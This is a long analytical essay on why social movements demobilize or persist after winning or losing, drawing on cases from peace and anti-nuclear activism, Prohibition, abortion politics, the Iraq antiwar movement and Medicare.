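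In a 1995 article that Colwell and Bond summarize, Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo used the same data to study which groups survived. Small groups, young but no longer new groups, and groups that lacked legitimacy were more likely to close. The main danger for small local groups was having too little money and formal structure to keep going. National groups did better if they worked on peace in general instead of one part of it and avoided affiliations that made them look disreputable. Many groups were young, with 47 percent of the larger ones and 67 percent of the smaller ones dating from 1980 or later. Many had started during the surge of the freeze years and had never been through a quiet period.

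The survey can't show how many of these closures the end of the Cold War caused. Small volunteer groups close all the time, and the survey had no comparison group, such as small environmental organizations over the same years. The recession of 1990 and 1991 must also have hurt fundraising. The surviving groups said the Persian Gulf War had affected them more than the changes in the Soviet bloc. Asked to rate from 0 to 6 how true it was that each event had had a major impact on them, the larger groups gave the war an average of 4.2 and the changes in the Soviet bloc 3.3. The smaller groups gave similar answers. But the groups hurt most by the changes in the Soviet bloc had probably already closed. A peace group can also overlook a drop in recruitment more easily than a war that gives it marches to organize.

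Their goals had also changed. In 1988, eliminating nuclear weapons worldwide was among the three most common top goals of both larger and smaller groups. By 1992, it was no longer among the top three for either, although thousands of nuclear warheads remained.

### SANE/Freeze and Peace Action

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign merged with SANE in 1987. SANE had survived the long lull in antinuclear activism after 1963 with a few staff and chapters, and had joined the protests against the Vietnam War, so the merger brought the freeze's national organization into what remained of the previous antinuclear movement. The new group, SANE/Freeze, became Peace Action in 1993. Wittner describes it as the largest grassroots peace and disarmament organization in the United States. That is a real achievement for a movement that had supposedly collapsed, though it falls far short of the scale of the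 million-person rally in New York.

In the doctoral dissertation *Issue status and social movement organization maintenance*, Smith followed SANE and its successor from 1981 to 1992. Smith measured the issue's standing by counting articles about nuclear weapons in three national publications, and found that membership rose and fell with coverage. The same thing happened at Bread for the World, an anti-hunger group, although hunger had not been much reduced. This suggests that an organization can lose members simply because its issue is out of the news, even if it hasn't won and the danger hasn't receded. The comparison can't settle whether coverage brought in members or the same events produced both.

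Both groups responded by taking on more issues and connecting their old cause to whatever was attracting attention. Smith found that this helped to maintain the groups but tended to change their identity. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* found a similar broadening among peace groups generally, and calls the new arguments "retention frames" because they help keep committed activists. According to Colwell and Bond, these activists want a fuller and more radical account of what is wrong with the world, while newcomers are easier to reach with a simple message. A group that adapts its message to its remaining members may therefore find it harder to replace those who leave. The freeze, by contrast, had grown because Forsberg persuaded activists to reduce their program to one demand that most Americans already accepted.

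## US opposition to nuclear power after reactor orders stopped

The campaign against nuclear power plants, which supplied the freeze with some of its early activists, fought one construction site at a time. Each site gave opponents a place to march, a company to blame and a deadline. Federal rules also helped them, because a utility needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it, and opponents could contest both. But construction at each site ended when the company finished or abandoned the plant, and once utilities stopped ordering reactors, there were no new sites to oppose. By this reasoning, the movement should have shrunk as construction ended, whether or not its opponents had caused it to end.

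Utilities and government agencies ordered 70 reactors in 1973 and 1974, 13 over the next four years, and none from 1979 to 2003, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. They canceled 124 of the 259 reactors ever ordered.

Two coalitions led the best-known protests. The Clamshell Alliance formed in July 1976 to stop a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and the Abalone Alliance fought the Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast. The table lists their protests alongside reactor orders. Its figures come from sources including the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989* and Carlsson, in *Anti-Nuclear, Anti-War Politics in the 1970s-80s*.

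| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors canceled | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | Scattered local opposition |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | A farmer topples a weather tower at a planned site in Montague, Massachusetts |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | The utility postpones Montague indefinitely |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | About 200 arrests at Seabrook |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 1,415 arrests at Seabrook, 47 at Diablo Canyon |
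| 1978 | 2 | 13 | Legal rally of about 18,000 at Seabrook; almost 500 arrests at Diablo Canyon |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | Three Mile Island accident in March; at least 50,000 rally in Washington in May |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | Smaller, rougher protests at Seabrook |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | About 1,900 arrests at Diablo Canyon |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 1,360 arrests at a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California |

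### What stopped the orders

Reactor orders had collapsed by 1975, a year before the Clamshell Alliance formed and four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The most likely causes are economic. Utilities had expected demand for electricity to double every ten years, but after the 1973 oil embargo and a recession, demand did not grow at all in 1975. *What Can Be Done to Revive the Nuclear Option?* (1989), a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, adds that inflation and interest rates soared. This affected reactors more than other plants because they cost so much and took so long to build. By the end of September 1974, utilities had already deferred 70 of the reactors they had ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

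Utilities also canceled about 90 coal- and oil-fired plants, and GAO attributes those cancellations to many of the same economic pressures. No national protest movement was occupying those sites, so weak demand could evidently lead utilities to cancel a plant without pressure from activists.

Regulation also raised costs. The government had 11 regulatory guides for nuclear plants in 1970 and about 370 by January 1989. Some of the new rules followed accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Opponents forced others, winning a 1971 court case that required utilities to file environmental impact statements with their applications. The lawsuits and hearings of the early 1970s are therefore more likely to have influenced orders than the better-known mass arrests.

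Opponents could do the most damage by causing delay, especially when interest rates were high. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a half-built plant. If work stops for five years, the debt grows to $1.28 billion at 5 percent interest and to $1.76 billion at 12 percent. Seabrook was planned to have two reactors for less than $1 billion in total. When it opened in 1990 with only one, it had cost $6.2 billion, according to WVCB's *25 years later, Seabrook remains pivotal in nuclear debate* (2015).

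The Clamshell Alliance's *Nukes' Achilles Heel* credits activists with cutting off funding for the Seabrook nuclear plant. The plant's main owner had been charging customers for construction before the plant produced any power. Anger over the charge helped to defeat Governor Meldrim Thomson in 1978, and his successor banned the charge the following year. The owner later went bankrupt. This is a plausible account of what happened to Seabrook, but reactor orders had collapsed across the country four years before the ban.

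Countries such as France and Japan, where the state or state-run companies generally paid for reactors and licensing was centralized, did not have the same slump. American hearings may have given opponents more chances to obstruct, or governments may have been better able than private utilities to bear the cost. Most likely, economic trouble ended the orders, while opposition and regulation stopped some of the plants already under way and made utilities more reluctant to order again.

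### A halt that looked like a defeat

Many activists didn't notice that they were getting much of what they wanted, because the fall in reactor orders was much harder to see than the plants still being built. Utilities were finishing reactors they had ordered years earlier, so the number in operation rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990. Bill Moyer, an organizer who took part in the Seabrook protests, later wrote that some activists thought by 1978 that the movement was losing and dying out. No reactor had closed as a direct result of nonviolent action, and both Seabrook and Diablo Canyon were still under construction.

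An organizer in California did recognize a win. In 1976 the state's voters considered a ballot measure that would have blocked new plants until someone solved the problem of nuclear waste, and would have forced existing plants to cut their output by 5 percent a year if the problem remained. A few weeks before the vote, the legislature passed a law with the restriction on new plants but without the cuts. The ballot measure then lost. When people consoled Alvin Duskin, who had helped to fund and organize it, he told them the campaign had won because California would get no new reactors. The law probably drew votes away from the stronger ballot measure, as in the experiments where support for a carbon tax fell once a weaker policy was offered. But the law was still a strong restriction on new plants, although it didn't stop Diablo Canyon, which was already under construction.

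### What happened near canceled reactors

One large statistical study has tested whether activists stop protesting once a reactor planned near them is canceled. In *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, Piazza and Perretti (2019) studied 2,025 US counties that had a proposed reactor within 100 miles at some point between 1960 and 1995. They counted protests reported in The New York Times, 341 of which were against nuclear power. Each canceled reactor nearby was associated with 27 percent more anti-nuclear protest in a county, while each completed one was associated with 14 percent less, or about 18 percent less in the version of the model that also includes cancellations. They conclude that victory emboldens local activists and defeat discourages them.

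The 27 percent is easy to misread. The same model also counts reactors still under development, and each of those goes with about 28 percent more protest. A cancellation moves one reactor from the "under development" count to the "canceled" count, so the net change is close to nothing:

after a cancellation: 1.27 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.99

after a completion: 0.82 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.64

Protest therefore stayed near its planning-stage level when the utility canceled a reactor, and fell by about 36 percent when the utility finished one. "Emboldened" seems too strong a word for this, but the result still fits poorly with the theory that movements fade when they lose their targets. By that theory, protest should fall more after a cancellation, which removes the target, than after a completion, which leaves a plant to protest against.

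One reason may be that activists who won usually had another site nearby to oppose. Sam Lovejoy, the farmer who toppled the tower at Montague, helped found the Clamshell Alliance after the utility postponed the plant there. Protests also spread to Vermont Yankee and Yankee Rowe, two nearby plants that had been running without controversy. Piazza and Perretti studied local fights and doubt that their results apply directly to broader movements, so their study offers little evidence about what happens when nobody is proposing reactors anywhere in a country.

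The estimates are also rough. Anti-nuclear protests were so rare in the data that the average county would have had one about every 200 years, and The New York Times probably missed many small ones. Many cancellations came in the same years as the national peak in protest, and the main model would not run with a separate control for each year. A simpler model with those controls gave a similar pattern.

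Seabrook doesn't fit the theory of lost targets well. Work on the plant continued until 1986, but for most of that decade it drew no mass protests. Demonstrations picked up when the plant needed an operating license, around the time of the 1986 accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. In June 1989 police arrested 687 people who had climbed the fence with makeshift ladders. People apparently came out when officials were about to make a decision or when an accident elsewhere had frightened them, and a half-built reactor alone wasn't enough.

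### The quarrel over the fence

Some former members blame the Clamshell Alliance's decline on a split over tactics. In 1978, as the group planned its largest occupation yet, New Hampshire's attorney general, Thomas Rath, offered it a legal rally on the site if everyone agreed to leave afterward. In the Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, Cindy Girvani Leerer, who sat on the group's coordinating committee, writes that the committee at first refused. Then newspapers warned of a violent invasion, and all but one of the local landowners who had promised the protesters space to gather backed out. At an emergency meeting, the committee accepted Rath's offer without fully consulting the local groups, many of which had trained for months to get arrested.

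The rally drew about 18,000 people, including many local residents who would never have joined an illegal protest. But members who felt betrayed formed a dissident caucus, and after the Three Mile Island accident they proposed a new occupation by cutting through the fence. When the alliance did not approve it, they started their own group. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, by a former staff member, describes protesters arriving in 1979 and 1980 with bolt cutters and grappling hooks. The police fought them off instead of making mass arrests, and this time the public sympathized more with the state.

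The timing is evidence against the split as the cause of the whole movement's decline. The national rallies of 1979 came almost a year after the quarrel began, and the Abalone Alliance made its biggest effort in 1981. The quarrel clearly harmed the group at Seabrook, but Leerer thinks disunity would have ended the group even if the occupation had gone ahead. Members had promised themselves that each occupation would be ten times the size of the last. Arrests rose from 18 to 180 to 1,415, but that growth could not have continued much longer. She also thinks many members had come to want the experience of occupying the site more than the slow work of keeping local support. The group had also lost a useful enemy when a centrist replaced Thomson as governor.

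### From reactors to warheads

Many activists moved to the campaign against nuclear weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook anti-nuclear protest* reported that the Clamshell Alliance joined a public education program on both nuclear power and nuclear weapons in the summer of 1980. The move was abrupt in California, where the Abalone Alliance blockaded Diablo Canyon for two weeks in September 1981, just as federal regulators granted the plant a license for low-power tests. The alliance's spokeswoman said this would be the last "large action" before the group turned to education.

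The Livermore Action Group formed in Berkeley the next month to oppose the nearby weapons laboratory. According to the *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records* (Ets-Hokin, 2022), 7,000 people demonstrated at the laboratory over two days in 1982. Fewer came in 1983. The organizers held no blockade there in 1984 because they feared it would be weaker still. The group dissolved in 1985, after the freeze campaign had also begun to shrink.

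Carlsson writes that Bay Area activists turned to Livermore when they could no longer stop Diablo Canyon, which suggests they were responding to defeat. But the arms race may also have drawn them, since it frightened far more people in 1981 than in 1977. The county data cannot separate these explanations. Protests against nuclear weapons were about 25 percent more frequent for each completed reactor nearby and 32 percent more frequent for each canceled one. But the running totals of completed and canceled reactors could only rise, so they were highest in the 1980s, when the freeze campaign was drawing protesters everywhere.

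The organizations that fought reactors lost members, but many of those people remained as active as before, using the same small groups and the same training in nonviolence. The total number of activists might not have fallen at all by 1982.

### What local opponents could still do

Activists who kept opposing nuclear power had the most success where a state or local government had some authority over the plant. On Long Island, Suffolk County and New York State refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham plant. Shoreham received its full license in April 1989, but its owner shut it two months later and never restarted it. Also in June 1989, Sacramento voters closed Rancho Seco, an unreliable reactor owned by their public utility. Hundreds of people went to jail at Seabrook in those same weeks, but that plant opened in 1990. State opposition did not always succeed. Massachusetts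 had also refused to take part in Seabrook's evacuation planning, but federal regulators licensed the plant anyway.

Opponents had another lasting issue in nuclear waste. In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for a permanent repository. Nevada's politicians fought the project for more than two decades, until the Obama administration abandoned it. California's 1976 law bars new reactors until the country has a way to dispose of the waste, so Nevada's resistance also helped keep California's ban in force.

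By 1991, callers to the Abalone Alliance reached an answering machine with a message about the blockade's ten-year reunion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘You Learn to Live With It’*. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a small local group founded in 1969 to oppose the Vietnam War, was still active. It had fought Diablo Canyon in the courts since 1973 and had never depended on crowds, so it lost less when they left. Paul Gunter, one of the first 18 people arrested at Seabrook, and his wife, Linda, later founded Beyond Nuclear, a small national watchdog group that still campaigns against reactors and weapons.

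### When the industry came back

No company started building a new reactor in the United States between 1977 and 2013. In *Nuclear Power in the USA*, the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, attributes this mainly to cheaper gas and to the delays of the 1970s and 1980s. Utilities then began building two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned the project in 2017 because of cost, after spending about $9 billion. The Vogtle reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion. Environmental groups had challenged Vogtle's license in federal court and lost in 2013.

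Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia also repealed their restrictions on new reactors between 2016 and 2022, and Illinois began to lift its own in 2023. California's legislature voted in 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon open until 2030, although its owner had agreed with environmental groups and unions to close it by 2025. Mothers for Peace went back to court to stop the extension, without success.

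The nuclear industry then gained rich customers that needed electricity for data centers. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, and in 2025 Google made a similar deal for the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The federal government lent money to restart Three Mile Island and the Palisades plant in Michigan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered faster licensing and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. That October his administration announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion worth of Westinghouse reactors.

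Beyond Nuclear and several local groups tried to stop the Palisades restart through the licensing process, but a panel of administrative judges rejected their objections in 2025. The groups had lawyers, a few experts and decades of knowledge about the plant, but far fewer people than the thousands who had once blocked the gates at Diablo Canyon. They also had fewer allies. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of reactor safety in the 1970s, argued in 2018 for helping safe but unprofitable plants stay open, because gas and coal would replace much of their power if they closed.

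In Gallup's polls, support for nuclear power fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016, when a majority opposed it for the first time since Gallup began asking in 1994. By 2025 support was back up to 61 percent. No mass movement returned even in 2016, when most Americans were opposed and Vogtle was under construction. Opponents didn't care enough to act, and few organizations were left that could have persuaded them to. Pacific Standard's *The No Nukes That Turned to Slow Nukes* reported that opposition around Diablo Canyon was still intense after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, but that the industry's supporters cited the lack of large protests as proof that the movement had declined.

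The revival had causes other than demobilization. In the more than thirty years between the Diablo Canyon blockade and the start of work at Vogtle, climate change gave environmentalists a reason to want reactors, gas prices rose and fell, and a generation grew up with no memory of Three Mile Island. Even a movement as large as the one of 1979 might not have stopped a revival backed by Microsoft and the White House. The way reactor orders had ended probably mattered at least as much as demobilization. In most of the country no law had stopped them, so the industry had no ban to repeal once customers and the government were willing to pay. In California it still had to get the 1976 law changed before anyone could build a new plant.

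## Why winners stand down and losers organize

Many reforms erode once their supporters leave, although California's 1976 restriction on new reactors outlasted the mass protests against them. After a landmark win, most supporters have what they asked for and can turn to something else, while opponents have a definite loss to reverse and, because of loss aversion, an extra reason to try. Officials still have to decide how strictly to enforce the new law, and they hear mainly from whichever side keeps paying attention.

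The imbalance is greatest in cases like Edelman's regulated industry, where a law gives a little to many people and takes a lot from a few. Suppose a law saves 50 million households $4 a year each and costs ten companies $15 million a year each. The households gain $200 million and the companies lose $150 million. But hardly anyone will give up an evening to defend $4, while a company that spends $1 million on lobbying can expect to recover it if the lobbying raises the chance of a year's relief from the law by about 7 percentage points.

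### What makes a reform last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened after the passage of American reforms in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing. According to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), most of them later lost much of their force, often without being repealed. In one version of this, which Patashnik calls "smothering", a reform remains law while newer policies defeat its purpose.

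Outright termination is less common. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) cites an estimate that a federal spending program has a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, or about 10 percent over the decade. A group that watches only for repeal bills could therefore miss most threats to the policy it won.

Policy feedback is the effect that a policy has on later politics. It helps a law that soon gives particular people something they will fight to keep. Social Security almost failed to do this. Workers began paying the tax for it in 1937, but the original law delayed retirement benefits until 1942. A separate program for poor old people was already paying out and was more popular. Congress moved the first benefits up to 1940 and made them more generous, then expanded the program again in 1950. Andrea Campbell's research, which Patashnik and Zelizer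 cite, found that Social Security helped make older people the most politically active age group in the country. The law had taken away much of the Townsend movement's appeal, but it eventually created a far stronger constituency.

Spreading the benefits widely can have the opposite effect. The Model Cities program of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate aid on about a dozen struggling cities. To get it through Congress, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money. No city received enough to care much about the program, and it was merged into another funding scheme a few years later.

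A reform also lasts longer if it changes who is around to fight over it. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also scheduled the abolition of the agency that had protected them from competition. New airlines entered the market and invested in new routes, and some of the companies that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt. These changes made the old system hard to restore. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, but it didn't change how Congress wrote tax bills or which lobbyists asked for favors. New loopholes soon appeared, some with the support of President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed.

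Even the people a law helps may turn against it. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, and charged richer recipients up to $800 more a year to help pay for it. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would owe the full $800. Support collapsed, including among poorer recipients who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

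Patashnik's second book on the subject, *Countermobilization*, looks at the opponents. According to SoRelle's (2025) review, it argues that losers organize when they have a motive, the means and an opportunity. They have a motive when a policy visibly changes who pays or who benefits. Their means are money, members and existing organizations. They have many opportunities in the American system, because a group that loses in Congress can try a court, a state legislature or the next president. Patashnik also includes policies that provoked no backlash, such as the savings and loan bailout.

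SoRelle objects that Patashnik's definition of backlash includes ordinary lobbying by people who want to avoid a loss. She suggests keeping the word for cases where people feel their standing in society is under threat, as when conservatives in North Carolina fought legal protections for transgender people that caused them no direct loss. The distinction helps predict who will organize, since a group that feels insulted may fight a law that doesn't affect its income. But a company's lobbyists can do as much damage to a movement's win as angry citizens can.

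### The Anti-Saloon League after its victory

Few American movements have won as completely as the one against alcohol. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in January 1919, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor nationwide from January 1920. No amendment had ever been repealed. The Anti-Saloon League, which had led the campaign through a network of Protestant churches, expected its income to continue.

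Westerville History Museum's *The Unraveling of National Prohibition* explains that once Prohibition became law, churchgoers thought the battle was over and saw less reason to give to the Anti-Saloon League. Pegram (2008), in *Hoodwinked*, reports that the League's receipts fell by more than $10,000 a month between 1923 and 1924, and he quotes a description of the result as a "very critical crisis". In early 1924 a New York court convicted the head of the state's League of a crime involving its funds, which may also have discouraged donors.

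The League's leaders also disagreed about what to do with their victory. Wayne Wheeler, its chief lobbyist, wanted to press officials to enforce the law as he had pressed legislators to pass it. Ernest Cherrington, who ran its publishing, wanted to persuade people to give up alcohol voluntarily. Westerville History Museum's *Post-Ratification* describes how Wheeler maneuvered in 1924 to have his candidate, Francis Scott McBride, chosen as superintendent over Cherrington. Wheeler died in 1927, and when the League's leaders next met, they were still divided between McBride and Cherrington, according to Time's *To Make a Better Country*. Before 1919 both factions could work for the amendment, but afterwards no single goal obviously came next.

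The League was still much richer than its opponents. Time's *National Affairs* put the national League's enforcement funds at about $500,000 a year from 1921 to 1925, on top of millions raised by the state leagues. The main repeal group, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, took in $275,545 in the first nine months of 1926, according to Time's *Prohibition*. The loss of income weakened the League, but its opponents did not win by having more money in those years.

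### The opponents who came later

Brewers, distillers and saloon keepers had the most to lose from Prohibition and had opposed it hard. Kyvig (1979) writes in *Repealing National Prohibition* that their opposition "quickly withered" after it passed because fighting on seemed pointless. The law had also closed their legal businesses, cutting off much of the income that had paid for their earlier campaign.

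The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment started in 1918, before Prohibition was ratified, and by 1926 it claimed 750,000 members, according to Gale's *Papers of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment and the Women's Organization*. The industrialist Pierre du Pont joined in the mid-1920s. Dighe, in *Pierre S. du Pont and the Making of an Anti-Prohibition Activist*, credits him with turning the association into a well-organized and well-financed source of propaganda.

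Pauline Sabin, a wealthy New York Republican, at first supported the Eighteenth Amendment because she thought it would help her two sons. She changed her mind as she watched politicians vote for stricter enforcement and then drink cocktails, and came to believe that children were growing up with contempt for the law. At a congressional hearing in 1928, the president of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union said that she represented the women of America. Sabin recalled thinking that the president didn't represent her.

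In May 1929 Sabin and 23 other women launched the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform at a Chicago hotel. According to Kyvig, it claimed 100,000 members within a year, 300,000 by April 1931, 600,000 a year later and 1.5 million when repeal came. Nobody can verify those numbers, but the group's main contribution didn't require 1.5 million activists. Politicians had assumed that women would vote almost as a bloc to keep Prohibition, and a large, respectable women's group for repeal made that hard to believe.

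Opinion had started moving toward repeal before the Depression. In 1924, 50.5 percent of Massachusetts voters approved a state prohibition law. Four years later, 62.6 percent voted to have their state senators ask Congress to begin repeal. In April 1929, 63.3 percent of voters in Wisconsin voted to repeal the state's enforcement law. The Literary Digest, a magazine that ran huge mail-in polls, found support for repeal at 20.6 percent in 1922 and 40.4 percent in 1930. Support for Prohibition as it stood fell by 8 points, while support for a compromise that would allow beer and wine fell by 11. The polls did not use random samples, but if the direction is right, repeal gained more from people who had wanted a looser law than from those who had wanted to keep the existing law.

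Even so, few people thought repeal possible until the economy collapsed. The Depression made the jobs and taxes from legal alcohol much more attractive. In June 1932, John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had been among the League's largest donors, publicly called for repeal. The states ratified the Twenty-first Amendment in December 1933, ending national Prohibition. A stronger League might have delayed ratification, since thirteen states could have blocked it. But the League's decline was probably a smaller cause of repeal than the Depression and the effects of Prohibition itself.

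Prohibition fits poorly with the view that a reform survives by destroying its opponents' businesses. It shut down an industry but gave hardly anyone a legal income that depended on keeping the law. It also burdened millions of drinkers, and people like Sabin who had expected social benefits believed it was doing social harm instead. Repeal had a firmer base because it gave brewers, bar owners, their employees and tax collectors a stake in legal alcohol. Both of the main repeal groups disbanded after winning, and national Prohibition has never returned.

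### Abortion before and after Roe

Much of the anti-abortion movement existed before the Supreme Court struck down most state bans on abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in January 1973, though people often describe the movement as a reaction to that ruling. The National Right to Life Committee began in 1968 under the Catholic bishops. In 1972 New York's legislature voted to repeal the liberal abortion law it had passed two years before, but the governor vetoed the repeal. That November, voters in Michigan and North Dakota rejected proposals to loosen their states' laws.

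*Roe* gave the local campaigns against abortion a common national target and brought in people from states where abortion had not been much of an issue. The opponents also had an organization that the brewers of 1919 lacked, because many opponents met in churches, which the ruling did not close.

*The Pro-Choice Movement* (1991), by the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg, describes how the winning side kept going after *Roe*. Some activists left because they believed they had won, but others stayed because their opponents soon showed that the ruling was not safe. Several organizations had also acquired paid leaders and regular procedures, which kept them running when volunteers were scarce. NARAL, founded in 1969 to repeal abortion bans, changed its name after the ruling and began defending abortion rights.

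Its opponents had their first major success in Congress in 1976 with the Hyde Amendment, which stopped Medicaid, the health program for poor people, from paying for most abortions. Medicaid had been paying for roughly 300,000 a year. The constitutional right was unchanged, but many poor women could no longer afford an abortion. The amendment resembles what Patashnik calls smothering, and it gave the abortion-rights side a clear loss to organize around. Both movements then grew through repeated fights over funding, state restrictions and judicial appointments.

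*Roe* lasted 49 years, so its supporters can't have been wholly complacent, as some allege they were. But the people who benefited from the ruling were harder to organize than retirees who get a monthly check. Most women who had an abortion needed the right only once or twice, and many preferred not to discuss it. People who opposed abortion on religious grounds, by contrast, often met every week.

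### The roles reverse after Dobbs

In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and abortion-rights supporters became the side with a loss to reverse. Donations poured into abortion funds, the mostly local groups that help people pay for abortions and travel. The National Network of Abortion Funds reported that its members spent about $37 million helping nearly 103,000 people pay for abortions in the year after the ruling, 88 percent more than they spent the year before. That figure measures spending, so it probably understates how quickly donations arrived.

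By 2024 many local abortion funds said that donations had fallen from their peak while requests for help kept rising, and some had to limit their grants or stop taking requests for part of the month. In July 2024 the National Abortion Federation, which runs a large national assistance program, cut its usual contribution from 50 percent of the cost of an abortion to 30 percent. This fits Miller and Krosnick's suggestion that alarm is more effective for recruiting people than for keeping them.

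Voters stayed engaged for longer. The abortion-rights side won all six statewide ballot measures on abortion in 2022, including those in conservative Kansas and Kentucky, and won another in Ohio in 2023. In 2024 it won in seven of ten states and lost in Florida with 57 percent of the vote, because amendments there need 60. Voting is much easier than donating regularly, and the measures often let voters directly reverse the loss.

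Anti-abortion groups also stayed active after winning *Dobbs*. They had spent decades preparing to restrict abortion state by state once *Roe* fell, and many saw the ruling as permission to start. They also had a new target in abortion pills mailed from states where abortion was legal. Their experience suggests that movements are less likely to demobilize after a win that shifts the fight to new places and leaves their larger goal unmet.

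### When a friendly party wins

The American movement against the Iraq War lost its crowds without any comparable ruling or law. To study how this happened, Heaney and Rojas (2011), in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators at 27 protests from January 2007 to December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They also interviewed movement leaders and observed protests. According to *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), the survey questions covered people's backgrounds and the parties and organizations they belonged to.

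These dates cover the years after Democrats won control of Congress in November 2006 and Barack Obama's first year as president. In that time the largest rallies shrank from hundreds of thousands of people to thousands and then to hundreds, according to a passage from the researchers' later book that appears in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*. Heaney and Rojas conclude that many Democrats had come to protest against a Republican president as much as against a war. Once their party was winning, these protesters felt less threatened and stayed home.

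American troops were still in Iraq, and Obama sent tens of thousands more to Afghanistan in 2009. Heaney said the antiwar movement should have been furious, but attendance and money kept falling.

Partisanship can't directly account for the whole decline. Reason's *Peace Nixed* reports that Democrats made up as much as 54 percent of the protesters. At that share, a rally of 200,000 would still have had about 92,000 people if every Democrat had left, but only a few hundred came in the end. According to Heaney and Rojas, the others left partly because Democrats had helped hold broad coalitions together, and without them the movement split into smaller, more radical groups that could not organize large events. Many activists were also worn out after years of protest, and the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 made funding scarce.

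The survey was also limited to people who still came to protests. It can show how the mix of protesters changed, but the researchers had to infer why others stopped coming. In late 2008 the Bush administration agreed with Iraq to withdraw all American troops by the end of 2011, so opponents of that war could reasonably think the danger was receding. Afghanistan is stronger evidence for partisanship because that war was growing. But Obama had campaigned on sending more troops there, and many Democrats who opposed the Iraq War had never opposed the one in Afghanistan.

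Cortright, who helped found the antiwar coalition Win Without War, thinks "collapse" is the wrong word. He says activists moved from marches into campaigns and lobbying because they saw a chance to elect people who would end the Iraq War. As the last troops left in December 2011, a White House official phoned to thank him and other activists for making the withdrawal possible.

Electing Obama may well have done more to end the war than another march. But that explains why activists marched less in 2007 and 2008 better than it explains 2009, when there was no presidential candidate to elect and a new escalation to oppose. Heaney and Rojas also say that movement leaders stopped sponsoring lobby days after the 2006 election, just as Congress had become more receptive. If activists had simply exchanged marching for lobbying, there should have been more lobby days.

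### When losers accept defeat

The American Medical Association fought government health insurance for decades, and after Medicare passed in 1965 it could have urged doctors to boycott the program. President Lyndon Johnson invited its leaders to the White House for what they thought was an event about Vietnam. When a reporter asked about a boycott, Johnson answered that of course the doctors would support the law of the land, and told one of the leaders to confirm it. Patashnik and Zelizer write that Johnson was confident because he expected older people to defend their benefits and the public to blame any doctor who refused to treat them. Medicare was running within a year and paid doctors for treating patients who had often been unable to pay.

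Medicare's opponents kept their organization and money but lost much of their reason to fight. Airlines that went out of business after deregulation could no longer fight it, even though they still had a reason to. After 1933, supporters of Prohibition could fall back on state and local bans, so they could accept national defeat without giving up everything. Howard Hyde Russell, the Anti-Saloon League's founder, said on the day of repeal that if drys could not have the whole loaf, they would take half, or even a crumb.

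The cases differ in what the win gave its supporters and what it left to its opponents:

| Win | Who gained a lasting stake | What opponents kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, 1919 | Few people with a legal income from it | Voters, rich donors and state referendums | Repeal in 1933 |
| Repeal of Prohibition, 1933 | Alcohol businesses, workers and governments collecting tax | State and local bans | Lasted after both main repeal groups disbanded |
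| Medicare, 1965 | Older people, then doctors and hospitals | A powerful association with less to gain from fighting | Doctors took part and the program grew |
| *Roe v. Wade*, 1973 | Many women, who were hard to organize | Churches, legislatures and a route through the courts | Restrictions from 1976, reversal in 2022 |
| Airline deregulation, 1978 | New airlines and their investors | No agency to restore regulation | Lasted |
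| Tax reform, 1986 | Taxpayers, most of whom gained a little | Lobbyists and the same congressional procedures | New loopholes |

These cases are not a random sample. Books about reform tend to pick laws that failed dramatically or succeeded well, so a law that neither side cared about would not appear in the table. Still, the comparison suggests that a movement can most safely stand down when other people have begun to depend on its win and the losers have little to gain by reopening the issue. A movement that won a ban whose benefits nobody can see, or whose opponents will grow richer and more numerous, has to find a way to keep defending it.

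Beneficiaries who are motivated and well organized cannot always protect a victory. After the Civil War, constitutional amendments and federal laws gave Black men in the South the right to vote. They used it to win elections, and they built dense networks of local organizations. White Southerners responded with violence and then with laws that kept Black citizens from voting. Black voters needed federal troops and courts to enforce their rights, but the troops withdrew, the courts were unsympathetic, and in 1890 senators filibustered a bill for federal supervision of elections.

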